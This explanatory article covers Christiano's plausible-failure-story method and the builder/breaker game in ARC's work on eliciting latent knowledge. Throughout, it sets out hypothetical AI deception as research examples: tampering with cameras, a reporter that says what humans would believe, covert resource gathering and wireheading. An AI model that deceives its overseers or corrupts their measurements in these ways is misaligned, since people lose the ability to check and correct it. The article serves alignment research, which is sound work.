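# The plausible failure story criterion in alignment research

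## The research loop and the problem it was applied to

The plausible failure story criterion is a standard for judging proposed training methods in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Researchers who apply the criterion reject a method as soon as one of them can tell a coherent, step-by-step story in which it produces a dangerous model. The story must be consistent with what people know about the world and with any assumptions the researchers have stated, but it doesn't have to be likely.

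Paul Christiano described the research method behind this standard in 2021. He has a doctorate in learning theory, a mathematical branch of computer science, and ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before moving to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where he and his colleagues used the method. In 2021 they mostly invented training methods at a whiteboard and looked for cases where they would fail. ARC now looks for mechanistic explanations of neural networks, which are accounts of why the computation inside a network produces its behaviour. Christiano later left ARC but has returned as executive director, as he announced in *Returning to ARC* (2026).

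### Proposals and failure stories

Christiano thinks of an algorithm that might plausibly produce an aligned AI, then of a plausible story about how it fails, and then goes back to change the algorithm. A story can rule out a proposal by ending in egregious misalignment, his term for an AI that strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. It can also rule out a proposal by ending with a system that is safe but uncompetitive, because it costs far more or performs far worse than an AI developers could build without the safety measures.

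Christiano described the loop as a series of steps when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP in December 2021. Step one was to imagine a situation in which an AI would try to kill everyone even though its developers had used all the existing techniques. Step 1.5, as he called it, was to reduce that story to the fewest moving parts that still led to doom. Step two was to design an algorithm for that case alone. Step three would be to merge the algorithms for the various cases into one, but he described this as mostly a formality at that stage of the research. He usually went straight back to step one with the new algorithm and looked for a case it could not handle.

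If Christiano cannot find a failure story that applies to a whole family of algorithms, he fills in the details of the algorithm, because flaws are easier to find in a more specific proposal. If every algorithm he can think of seems to fail, he rechecks whether the stories contradict themselves or anything he knows.

Without the competitiveness condition, the game would be too easy to win, since anyone could propose a system too slow or too weak to do harm. Christiano therefore starts from an unaligned benchmark, which is an ordinary training method without safety measures, and compares a proposal with it on performance and the resources required. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a deliberately silly example in which the most efficient way to train a very intelligent AI is to reward it for delicious cakes, rated from 1 to 10. The resulting AI, Cakey, eventually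 launches a coup and forces people to rate all its cakes as 10s for the rest of time. Cakey is the benchmark, so an alignment researcher has to find a way to get cakes about as good, using about the same amount of computation, that doesn't lead to a coup.

Christiano's reasoning is that a developer who must choose between a safe system and a much more capable one may pick the capable one, and that the temptation grows with the gap. He acknowledged to Filan that other researchers don't accept so strict a condition. They think aligned systems could be a little slower or less intelligent, because people do not want to destroy the world and would hold off on deploying the dangerous ones. The method also doesn't set an exact limit on the extra cost. In 2021, Christiano thought it mattered a great deal whether alignment makes training 1.01 times or 101 times as expensive, and that researchers would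 need experiments to find out which.

### Why begin with the worst case

Most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on empirical facts, such as what neural networks learn and how their behaviour changes as they get bigger. Christiano wanted a training method that would work however those facts turned out. He conceded that this standard is much harder to meet and may be impossible, but he had three reasons for thinking it could also make the research easier.

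The plausible failure story criterion can speed up research, because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail often takes less time than working out how it will behave in practice. It also lets researchers study examples small enough to reason about, since an algorithm that must work in every plausible situation must also work in extreme and simplified ones. Finally, researchers don't have to forecast what AI will look like or how quickly it will advance, because the algorithm must already work in stories about a wide range of possible futures.

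Christiano and colleagues add a worry about timing. A strategy that works for human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, for instance because it relied on the AI being unable to outsmart people. If progress is fast, there may be little warning and little time to develop a replacement. They also point out that researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one, and that today's models may be too weak to show some of the problems at all. (They were writing in 2021, when models were far weaker than they are now.)

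These are reasons to expect quick progress on paper and to want a method that lasts. None of them implies that the failures in the stories will happen, and a proposal that the criterion rejects may well work in practice.

Many machine learning researchers told Christiano and his coauthors on the ELK report that theoretical alignment work lacks good feedback loops and has only a tenuous connection to real risks. Christiano and his coauthors share much of this concern. In response, they work only with strategies and counterexamples they believe they could make precise, and when they try and fail to do so, they treat the failure as something to learn from. Christiano told Filan that many people, both more and less worried about AI than he is, expect the search to go around in circles for years. In 2021, he estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which he could tell no plausible story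 of egregious misalignment.

The idea of looking for failures before they occur was not new. The ELK report cites a related 2015 article, *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Yudkowsky starts from AI systems that behave nicely until they reach some threshold of cognitive ability and less nicely after that. In some of these cases the system has formed no bad intention beforehand, so even a perfectly transparent view of its earlier thoughts would not reveal the problem. Researchers then have to foresee it by analysis, because observation comes too late. Yudkowsky anticipates the complaint that such a programme would be too pessimistic or would drift away from reality, and replies that people are demonstrably far too optimistic.

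Christiano and colleagues list three differences between this method and their own. They are more interested in the day-to-day process of producing research than in the philosophy behind it. They are more open to "weird" counterexamples, which seem plausible but unlikely. And they do not claim that anyone needs their method to align powerful AI. They use it the way theorists use proof and empirical researchers use experiment.

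The two texts show different day-to-day processes. The Arbital article has a note to pick three cases where its examples should be, while "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" spends most of its main text working through examples, one strategy and one counterexample at a time. They also differ on whether foresight is necessary, which affects how much the criterion has to deliver. Yudkowsky presents foresight as a duty that researchers cannot skip, whereas Christiano and his co-authors present their approach as one productive way of working and expect experiments to matter too.

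### The SmartVault

ARC applied the method to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of how to train a model to report what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot check. When ARC announced the 2021 report on ELK, it recommended the report as the clearest way to understand both the problem and ARC's research methodology.

The report introduces ELK through an imaginary security system called the SmartVault. A diamond sits on a pedestal in a building full of sensors and actuators (computer-operated moving parts such as doors and locks). The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work all the actuators to stop a sophisticated thief, so the owner trains an AI to do it.

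The central part of this AI is the predictor, which takes in what the camera has shown so far and a sequence of actions the vault might take, then forecasts what the camera will show next. People watch forecast videos and judge whether the outcome is good. Another model learns to imitate those judgments, and the SmartVault searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome people would judge to be good. Many action sequences are far too complicated for people to follow, but the SmartVault can still use them because people only have to evaluate the predicted outcome.

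A sequence of actions that nobody can follow might keep the diamond safe, swap it for a fake, or interfere with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. All three look the same on video. Since the search selects for videos that look good, it will pick tampering whenever tampering produces the best-looking video.

ARC's researchers think it is sensible to add more cameras or send somebody to look, but they do not want to depend on these measures. Extra sensors may fail against a sophisticated enough plan, and an owner who must keep adding them to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a bad position. A human inspector is also a sensor, and in the worst case the SmartVault incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

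ARC would rather ask the AI. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because someone is going to put a screen in front of the camera, its computation must contain information about the screen, or the forecast would have been wrong. People can also understand what it means for a camera not to show what is in the room. So the researchers attach a second output to the predictor, called the reporter. It shares the computation that the predictor uses to model what is happening, and draws on it to answer questions in plain language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the judges can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

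The report also states the problem in a general form. The unaligned benchmark consists of an architecture *M*, a loss function *L* that measures how badly *M* performs its task, and an optimisation algorithm that chooses the parameters of *M* to make *L* small. In the vault example, *M* is the predictor and *L* measures the error in its forecasts. A solution to ELK supplies a modified architecture *M*⁺ that can also answer questions, and a way of training it that uses a similar amount of computation. The trained *M*⁺ must run in about the same time as the benchmark, and its loss must be about as low when nobody is asking it a question. Above all, it must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another answer it could have given. The report does not formally define "knows" but relies on judgment, and argues that this is good enough as long as the failures found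 are blatant.

### The first round of the game

In the ELK report the loop becomes a game between a builder, who proposes training strategies, and a breaker, who looks for situations in which they go wrong. Christiano and colleagues divide each round into five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail.
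3. The builder describes the reporter that training should ideally produce in that test case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can try to show that the breaker's scenario is implausible, by asking for more details and finding an inconsistency in them, or by arguing that training would produce the desired reporter after all.

If the builder's objection succeeds, the breaker has to find a new test case. If it fails, the builder needs a new strategy, though in practice the researchers often let the builder revise the desired reporter first.

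The builder starts with the baseline proposal, the one most people would try first. It trains the reporter only on easy cases, because human judges would be fooled in the hard ones and couldn't label them reliably. During training, a weak AI operates the vault, so its actions are easy to follow and any tampering is obvious. The builder hopes that the reporter will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI takes over and the episodes become hard to follow. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" presents this hope as reasonable on its face, because the predictor already has to understand the situation to forecast it, and the most natural way to answer questions may be to put that understanding into words.

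For the test case, the breaker has to say how the predictor works inside, and chooses a Bayes net. This is a graph in which each node stands for a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends probabilistically on the first. A very small net for the vault might have a node for whether a robber gets in, with arrows to a node for whether the diamond is on its pedestal and another for whether a screen is in front of the camera. Both of those would have arrows to a node for what the camera shows. Once the values of some nodes are known, the rules of probability give updated odds for all the others. This calculation is called inference. For example, seeing a diamond on camera makes it more probable that the diamond is there, but leaves some probability that a screen is in front of the camera.

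In the breaker's test case, the predictor has an enormous net of this kind. It fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and for the actions, infers the rest, and so predicts the second part of the video. The people who label the training data have a different Bayes net in their heads. They see the actions and both parts of the video, and infer what happened in the room.

The builder now describes the reporter that training ought to produce, the direct translator. It converts what the predictor has inferred into the human's terms. A person might think of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor has a separate node for what occupies each point in space. The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is, checks which of the human's descriptions covers that point, and answers accordingly, regardless of what the video looks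 like.

The breaker replies with the human simulator. This reporter uses only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. In the report's terms, the direct translator fills in what the human *should* believe, while the human simulator fills in what the human *would* believe. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training language models under varying standards of oversight, still explains the ELK problem by contrasting these two reporters.

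The two reporters give the same answers on every episode in the training set, because the episodes were designed to be easy enough that what a person would believe is also true. The reporters therefore have the same loss, and the data give no basis for choosing between them through gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce the loss. If the labels contain any mistakes, the data favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes and the direct translator does not. The breaker does not need this advantage, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* mostly sets it aside by assuming perfect labels.

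The two give different answers only later, when the SmartVault finds a plan that would fool a person. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. With the human simulator, the search can again select a plan that involves tampering.

At step five the builder might object that no real neural network is a tidy Bayes net. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* agrees, but rejects this as a defence because a predictor that worked this way would be neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. The breaker therefore wins the round, although nobody has shown that training would produce the human simulator, or even that it is more likely than the honest reporter. The report claims only that it is not obvious which of the two gradient descent would find, and it notes that some people who are optimistic about alignment expect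 the baseline to work. Under the criterion, this uncertainty is enough to send the builder back to step one.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the tie by modeling the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of causal dependencies with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and its reward. In one example, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but nobody has measured the sunshine. The developers can check an answer about rainfall but not one about sunshine, so the reward cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone.

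The paper shows that correct feedback can sometimes give an agent an incentive to be honest. But an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluators would mark as true can do just as well in training. The paper proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

"With certainty" is the same demanding standard that the breaker applies, and the theorem does not establish how often the baseline would go wrong in practice. But it does mean that the builder cannot solve the problem just by eliminating labelling errors. It leaves open training that takes account of a model's internal computation as well as its answers, which is also the approach Christiano and colleagues ended up exploring in 2021, after several more rounds of the game.

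## How a failure story is built and checked

In the first round of the ELK game, the breaker won with a story that had four parts: a test case, the behaviour the builder wanted in that case, a bad model that scored just as well in training, and an ending in which the reporter answered that a missing diamond was safe.

The breaker can leave most of the test case unspecified, since details such as who is president don't affect whether a training strategy works. For ELK, Christiano and colleagues specify only how the predictor works inside and how the labellers answer questions. The reporter draws on the predictor's computation, so nobody can say what an honest reporter would do without knowing that computation. The labellers' answers matter because they determine which reporters get a low loss.

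The bad model has to be one that training could produce. If the builder can show that another model would score better or be easier for gradient descent to find, the story fails. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, set aside a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they expect realistic regularization, meaning the standard techniques that steer training away from needlessly odd models, to prevent it. A tie between the good model and the bad one is still enough for the breaker's story to hold, as it was in the first round.

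The story must then end with something bad happening. Christiano explains in the comments on *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021), the post that sets out the method, that he wants a description of how things go wrong. In the ELK game, the bad event is a blatantly false answer. This matters because people use the answers to decide which plans are safe, though it sounds much milder than an AI taking over. Christiano and colleagues maintain that every counterexample to ELK leads back to a situation in which a powerful AI deliberately and irreversibly disempowers humanity.

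The breaker also tries to defeat as many proposals as possible with one story. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who took up the game in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), thinks of the builder and the breaker as partners, so he wants counterexamples that refute a proposal's central idea and rule out everything similar. He takes it as a good sign if the breaker can raise only a fiddly technical objection to a rough plan, because a breaker who thought the whole idea was doomed should have told a story showing why. Demski's breaker can describe a plausible situation in which one of the builder's assumptions is false, or a situation that fits all the assumptions and still ends badly. The second kind of story shows that the builder's argument has a hole.

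Demski also warns against reading these stories as predictions. The breaker claims only that the reward signal can't rule out an AI trained by reward "wireheading", or seizing control of that signal. A newcomer to the alignment literature could easily conclude that researchers are confident this will happen. If a builder proposed a plan that relied on the AI wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if it doesn't.

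### When a wrong answer counts as a failure

A false answer from the reporter isn't enough to win a round of the ELK game. The model might have misunderstood the question, or it might have been wrong about the world and had no better answer to give. Christiano and colleagues therefore require the breaker to argue three things:

- **The model understands the question.** It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies what the words mean.
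- **The answer is unambiguously wrong.** The question is usually about something concrete that people can easily understand, such as whether the diamond is in the room.
- **The model knows the answer is wrong.** The best evidence is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

Suppose the SmartVault replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, and the predictor forecasts a video of a diamond for that reason. As with the screen in front of the camera, the predictor's computation must contain information about the swap. If the model can also predict how people use words like "diamond" and "still in the room", it should be able to answer "Is the diamond still in the room?", and a reporter that answers yes has failed on all three counts.

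The answer must be unambiguously wrong, so the breaker can't use border cases. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one has clearly committed a robbery, even if nobody can detect it. But if somebody replaces the atoms in the diamond one by one with new carbon atoms over many years, people could argue about whether this is a robbery, so a reporter that doesn't mention it hasn't clearly failed. Christiano and colleagues call the problem without such cases "narrow" ELK. They think a solution to it may be enough to deploy powerful AI safely and would be major progress in any case.

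The breaker can sometimes get around an ambiguity by asking a different question. In one of the ELK report's examples, somebody secretly replaces a chair with another that looks identical. If they replace it one tiny piece at a time, people may disagree about whether it is still the same chair. But the claim that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it is plainly false. The reporter doesn't need a theory of what makes a chair the same chair, as long as it can distinguish an undisturbed chair from one that somebody has made to look undisturbed.

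This kind of failure story works only where people already have an explanation that could be wrong. Suppose Bob is asked for a random number between 1 and 10 and says "7", but tiny machines in his brain influenced the choice. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the reporter's explanation, because people don't expect a more detailed one. If Bob says that Paris is the capital of France, people would explain that he learned it in school and remembers it. If a machine has taken over that part of his brain and produces the answer for him, that explanation is unambiguously wrong.

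The hardest of the three conditions to pin down is that the model *knows* its answer is wrong. In place of a formal definition, Christiano and colleagues give a list of features that together make a strong case. Suppose a model *M*, given the input *x*, answers the question *Q* with *A* when a different answer, *A′*, was better. Let *Z* be the thing in the world that *Q* is about. The breaker tries to construct an example in which:

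1. *Q* is unambiguously about *Z*, both for the input *x* and for the relevant training examples.
2. *A* and *A′* are very different. If they are estimates of a quantity, the gap between them is large compared with any uncertainty about the quantity.
3. *Z* has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
4. The model understands how people use the relevant words. It would also answer *Q* correctly in cases where people can judge *Z* correctly, if doing so lowered its loss.
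5. *Z* matters to the model's original task, so that the best output would have been very different if *Z* had been different.
6. Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks *Z*, and the model achieves a lower loss because it does.
7. On the input *x* itself, this feature gives the model a much lower loss in the real world, where *A′* is right, than it would have in a counterfactual world where *A* was the better answer.

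In the SmartVault, *Z* could be whether somebody has put a fake diamond on the pedestal, and the feature would be the part of the predictor's computation that represents the fake. The last item on the list requires that tracking the fake improved the predictor's forecast in the particular case where the reporter answered wrongly, not just that the predictor usually tracks fakes.

These features are not necessary conditions for knowledge, and Christiano and colleagues don't know how to test for them in an arbitrary model. They can imagine a breaker's example that has all seven and still leaves people feeling that the model didn't really know, in which case the builder would have to argue that it didn't. The decision ultimately rests on human judgment, which they call unsatisfying. But in 2021 there was little to dispute, because every approach to ELK they knew of had a counterexample in which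 the model obviously knew better. They would consider a proposal whose failures people could argue about significant progress.

### Pushing for detail

The knowledge criteria help the breaker decide whether a wrong answer counts. The breaker also has to check whether the events leading to that answer make sense together, which Christiano does by adding detail. *My research methodology* illustrates this check with three stories, each about a different proposal. The second and third proposals each try to fix the problem exposed by the previous story.

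The simplest proposal is to train an AI on human feedback. The AI chooses plans as the SmartVault does: a model predicts a video for each plan, and people judge the videos. In Christiano's failure story, the model captures more about reality than the people judging the videos understand. Some plans acquire influence in ways that the model readily predicts but people can't see. The AI can use this influence to hack the cameras and create a fiction that looks better than any future it could actually bring about. It therefore chooses a plan that covertly gathers resources and stages the fiction.

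Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain. For the purpose of rejecting the proposal, it was enough that he saw no contradiction between the story and anything he knew about the world. To find out whether he had missed one, he could push on the story from several directions:

- How does the AI fool people? Perhaps it sets some configuration files in a way that creates security holes nobody understands, then sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker.
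- Why does corrupting the measurements earn a higher score? Perhaps the developers wanted the AI to design a computing cluster, and it corrupts the benchmarks they use to estimate the cluster's performance.
- How does the training work? Perhaps the AI plans by searching a tree of possible moves, guided by a learned estimate of how promising each one is, and the developers spend 10% of their budget on having people evaluate its plans.

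In the comments, Christiano describes a rough order for these questions. He usually begins by describing the kind of model that training has produced, which has to behave well on the training examples and be capable of killing people in some other situation. Then he tries to refute the story by looking for a different model that would do better in training or that training would find more readily. If the story survives, he adds details as needed. When the details contradict one another, he backtracks and tries different ones. When he is fairly convinced that the remaining gaps could be filled consistently, he accepts the story and looks for a new algorithm or a new assumption about the world.

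Christiano sometimes fills a gap with a particular detail, sometimes with an argument that a suitable detail exists (for instance, that a big enough model could certainly compute some quantity), and sometimes with looser intuitions. He compares this to how theoretical computer scientists look for a graph that makes an algorithm run slowly. They might start with a vague hard case, such as two dense clusters with only two edges between them, and can usually see what would happen without writing out the whole graph. The comparison isn't perfect, since a theorist *could* write out every vertex and edge, whereas nobody can write out every fact about a world. But Christiano thinks researchers can be very exact about the parts that matter. If the bad model reasons by logical deduction, for example, they can specify its formal language and the order in which it searches for proofs.

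The builder can also ask for more detail. Christiano and colleagues represent human learning as changes to a Bayes net, but they accept that a builder may point out an important property of real learning that this model omits and demand a test case that includes it. They treat a vague counterexample like an informal proof in mathematics, as a shortcut that someone could make rigorous if necessary.

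The builder has the heavier burden in these exchanges. In a later round of the ELK game, the breaker supposes that an AI has learned something about the world that people could not discover through ordinary science with similar resources. The builder can suggest experiments that might teach people the same thing, and the breaker can say that each one would fail. To win, the builder has to show that these answers contradict each other, or give a general argument that people could learn anything gradient descent can. Christiano and colleagues say the general argument would be a valid move, but they didn't see how to make it.

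The story about hacked cameras has a gap, because a person has to write it and it involves a plan that people can't understand. One reader of *My research methodology* got around this by making both the overseers and the AI less intelligent. In this version, very dumb goblins build an AI as intelligent as an average human and ask it to assemble Ikea furniture. They watch predicted videos and give points for the amount of finished furniture they see. Goblins have trouble keeping track of objects they can't see, so the AI turns off the camera, drags in furniture from the office next door, and turns the camera back on. The goblins are delighted because they think the AI makes furniture appear by magic. They keep replacing the furniture that vanishes from the office, which gives the AI more to drag in.

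In this version, a human reader can follow every step of the deception, and the steps fit together. But it works because the reader chose a blind spot for the goblins. It doesn't show what blind spots human judges would have, or how easily a real AI would find them.

### Information that assistants cannot reach

A builder who accepts the story about hacked cameras might give the judges AI assistants, which could point out consequences of a plan that a person had missed. In *iterated amplification*, people and AI assistants break hard questions into easier ones, and the assistants improve over successive rounds of training. In *debate*, AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The hope in both cases is that people with enough help can evaluate plans they couldn't evaluate alone.

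Christiano's story against this whole family of methods begins with an AI that learns to model the world from many videos. Gradient descent tries many possible physical models and selects a good one, perhaps a complicated mixture of low-level physics and high-level abstractions. The model can predict what the cameras will show and also what happens off screen, such as what code is running on a computer in the next room. These predictions are economically valuable and have no good substitute.

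The assistants ought to be able to explain why the model is right about off-screen events. But the process that found the model was far more complex than anything the AI can do when it answers a question, and its intermediate results were too numerous and complicated for the AI to memorise. So there seems to be no way to divide the work of finding the model among assistants or debaters.

The developers can refuse to use a model they can't check, but then they lose its valuable predictions and fall behind competitors who use it. If they trust the model, the problem of hacked cameras remains, because the AI may find a plan in which computers outside their view take over the cameras, and the assistants can't access the information that would reveal it. The criterion rejects a proposal if the story ends with either an uncompetitive system or a dangerous one.

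Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, asked in the comments how Christiano decides that such a story is compelling enough to return to looking for algorithms. People had raised a similar objection to amplification for years. They doubted, for instance, that it could translate between two languages if everyone involved knew only one of them. Christiano's story looked to Shah like a clearer, more general version of this objection, and he wondered what had changed.

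Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until somebody proves it implausible. He thought he had always been able to tell a story about how amplification might fail, except perhaps briefly while writing one early proposal. Even so, until mid-2017 he had expected something like it to work without too many big changes. In 2016 he had thought that the learning needed for translation might happen inside the enormous tree of delegated questions. He later came to think that the results of studying each half of a dataset would be too large to memorise and too hard to recompute each time. He still didn't find it very obvious that the approach was hopeless, and he didn't think anyone had written up a very clean argument against it.

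A failure story means that the current version of a proposal isn't good enough. The builder still has to decide whether to repair it or abandon it, and Christiano said there was no clean line between making big changes to an algorithm and switching to a new one.

### A story that failed the check and came back

The third proposal in *My research methodology* is imitative generalization. The developers search for a description of the world that a person can use, perhaps with the help of aligned assistants, instead of letting gradient descent find a model that people can't understand. A good description has to look plausible to the person and let them predict the next part of a video. The hope is that a person who can predict the video this way can also use the description to work out whether an attacker has hacked the camera.

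In Christiano's story, the best description is extremely low-level, in terms of things like atoms. It predicts what people will do by simulating the atoms they are made of. The video data is also easy to read directly off the simulation, perhaps by finding the part that corresponds to the computer's memory. The AI learns to do this without learning anything else about how the atoms relate to people, diamonds or cameras.

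A little notation shows why training would stop there. Let *D* be the video data and let *z* be a description of the world. Training looks for the *z* with the highest value of

log P(*z*) + log P(*D* | *z*),

where P(*z*) is how plausible a person finds the description before considering the data, and P(*D* | *z*) is how well it enables them to predict the data. Let *z*₁ contain the low-level physics and the trick for reading off the video. Let *z*₂ contain the same things plus an account of which atoms make up the diamond. Both descriptions predict the video equally well, so the second term is the same for both. But *z*₂ makes additional claims that might be false, so P(*z*₂) is lower than P(*z*₁). Training selects *z*₁, and the person ends up with a description that predicts every pixel without telling them where the diamond is.

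Christiano could then either change imitative generalization to handle this situation or look harder at whether the situation was plausible. When he looked harder, he found that the story as he had told it was inconsistent. The computer running the simulation is part of the world, and the simulation sometimes has to include it. But a computer cannot run a detailed low-level simulation of physics that includes itself.

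The relief was temporary, because an AI that can't simulate every atom could still reason in a way that is unfamiliar to people. Its model of some parts of the world would have to be higher-level, but it could still be lower-level than anything people are familiar with or, more realistically, simpler than a model of atoms but alien to human thinking. Training would then favor leaving out the translation into human concepts, for the same reason as before. Christiano concluded that the repaired story could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalization.

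The repair worked because the argument didn't depend on the inconsistent detail, a perfect simulation of atoms. The comparison between *z*₁ and *z*₂ requires only that somebody can predict the video equally well without being told how the model's concepts relate to human ones. The check therefore removed an impossible assumption and showed which assumption the story depends on.

The repaired story is also much vaguer than the original. Christiano didn't say what the alien concepts are, how the AI combines them with its rougher reasoning, or whether there would still be an easy way to read off the video. He acknowledged that refining the story further might expose other contradictions with what people know about machine learning. He included it partly to show how far he would stretch the word "plausible", and he thought stories would probably feel stranger as they became more concrete.

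One commenter found a different gap, and couldn't see how the story leads to egregious misalignment at all. The commenter thought people would probably notice that the new description didn't let them predict the high-level things they care about. They could then have the AI search for a better description before it used this one to choose a plan.

The commenter has a point, because Christiano's story stops once training has found a useless description. It has a test case, a desired result and a bad result that scores better, but nothing terrible has happened yet. The earlier story about inaccessible information suggests two ways to finish it. If the developers reject every description they can't interpret, and the search finds no other that predicts as well, they end up with an uncompetitive system. If they use a description they can't interpret, they have to judge plans from predicted videos,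 and hacked cameras can fool them again.

Sending the AI back might work, but only if the search changes. With the same objective and the same data, *z*₁ would still score best. The developers would have to add a test of whether a person can answer questions about diamonds and people, and find a way to mark the answers in cases where people would be fooled. These changes make the commenter's suggestion a new proposal, which the breaker can attack in the next round. Christiano said there were many obvious ways to try to fix the problem, and that his story broke only the most obvious versions of the method.

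### Why the breaker does not win every time

Shah liked the method but had trouble seeing what would stop the breaker from giving the same reply to every proposal. While drafting a summary of *My research methodology* for the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that his core reason for worrying about AI was that people can't fully control what patterns of thought an algorithm learns, or how those patterns will behave in new circumstances. This concern applies to any proposal. Christiano answered that it wasn't quite a story because it didn't yet describe anything bad happening.

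Shah then gave him one:

1. The developers use an algorithm *A* to train a model *M* to do a task *X*.
2. When they designed *A*, they failed to consider some circumstance *C*.
3. *M* learned a heuristic *H*, which works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in *C*.
4. *C* happens, and the failure occurs in the real world.

Shah assumed that the AI could take a wide enough range of actions to do real damage. He saw nothing in the story that contradicted what people know about the world, though he didn't argue that it was likely. He admitted that he usually couldn't say what *C* and *H* were, at least if the developers had enough AI assistance to think of anything he could. To rule the story out, the developers would need a proof that the model's heuristics never fail in any circumstances, and he thought such a proof was close to impossible. He pointed out that human thinking also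 works only in certain domains, and that people had to learn new ways of coping when COVID-19 arrived.

Christiano replied that this was basically where he starts. He then asks what about *H* and *C* leads the model to kill people, how the model is thinking, and why that way of thinking also does well in training. An answer from the breaker gives the builder something specific to challenge. If every answer leads to a contradiction, the general story is implausible for that proposal, even though nobody could refute it before the breaker filled in the details.

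But Christiano also conceded that trivial stories of this kind "are certainly plausible". If one plausible story is enough to reject a proposal, and the trivial story is plausible, then the method as stated rejects every proposal. To avoid this, the method must also require the breaker to explain how the failure comes about.

There is a good reason for the requirement, and another comment on Christiano's post helps to bring it out. It describes the method as an example of a general technique called counterexample-guided search. The researchers want to prove a statement of the form

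∃*x* ∀*y* P(*x*, *y*),

which means that there is a proposal *x* that is safe in every plausible world *y*. Searching for a proposal and checking every world at the same time is difficult, so they keep a list *Y* of the bad worlds they have found so far. They pick a proposal and look for one world in which it fails. If they find one, they add it to *Y* and look for a new proposal that is safe in every world on the list. They stop when they can't find another bad world. At each step they are searching only for a proposal or only for a world, which is much easier than doing both.

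The story about the physics model is useful in this search because the builder can check whether any new version of imitative generalization would still leave out the human concepts. Shah's story isn't useful here, since "some circumstance you didn't consider" doesn't describe a world the builder can add to the list and design the next proposal around.

Christiano described two extremes in how much a breaker might explain. The breaker could tell the trivial story and stop, or keep adding detail until the story specifies the whole model, which would be hopeless for a model with a billion parameters. He works somewhere in between. He may press for more concrete detail about any part of a story, but only a limited number of times. If the story still makes sense after that, he has to admit that it seems plausible enough. He agreed with Shah that this involves discretion.

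Shah answered that he didn't think he could replicate this part, at least not yet, because it required intuition and discretion. He didn't mean that the method was bad. Ben Pace, who recommended Christiano's post to readers of the forum LessWrong, later took a similar but more admiring view. He called the post his favourite of Christiano's, partly because it makes clear which parts are technical and which are judgment calls. He counted the standard for a plausible failure story among the judgment calls.

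Because of this discretion, two careful researchers could examine the same proposal and disagree about whether anyone had rejected it. This matters less in the first round of the ELK game, where the breaker describes exactly how the human simulator produces its answers and why it gets the same loss as the honest reporter, so asking for more detail is unlikely to change the result. The repaired story about alien concepts leaves much more to the judgment of whoever tells it.

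Researchers can also accept a failure story too soon. A commenter on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* complained that the builder/breaker game encourages researchers to assume one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring only a tiny, contorted part of the solution space. In the commenter's experience, people hear a story about an AI that manipulates its feedback and conclude that basic reinforcement learning won't work, instead of asking which training settings would make the story true or false. Demski replied that a builder is free to make this argument. He suspected the real problem was that people treat counterexamples as conclusive and forget to return to proposals that had looked unpromising earlier.

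### A story about every scheme that uses helper models

A commenter called Ofer offered another story with very wide scope, aimed at any competitive alignment scheme that relies on helper models. These are AI systems that developers train along the way to help them build or check a more powerful one, like the assistants in iterated amplification. Ofer asks readers to suppose that no model the developers could find has both of the following properties:

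- It is useful enough to help create safe models or evaluate their safety, in a way that keeps the scheme competitive.
- It is so simple, weak or narrow that egregious misalignment is implausible, or else researchers could detect the misalignment in time without using any other helper.

The developers follow their scheme, and at some point they train an egregiously misaligned helper. They don't yet have another helper that could protect them from it.

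Ofer points to evolution for anyone who finds this implausible. The first mammal was weak enough to be safe but couldn't have helped with alignment research, while humans might be able to help but aren't weak enough to be safe. As far as Ofer can see, no creature on the evolutionary path between them had both properties. To the objection that evolution wasn't selecting for such a creature, Ofer replies that people don't know how to select for one either, at least not while searching competitively over machine learning models.

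By Christiano's rules, Ofer's story is more useful than Shah's but still unfinished. It doesn't contradict itself, and it identifies the stage at which the scheme fails. But the test case doesn't describe how any model works inside. Ofer describes the bad model only as "egregiously misaligned", without explaining what it learned or why it did well in training. The reasoning also has a gap. If every useful helper is too capable to trust and too hard to check, the developers can't be sure that their helper is safe, but it doesn't follow that the helper is misaligned. Ofer has to add that as a separate step, which is where Christiano would start pushing for detail.

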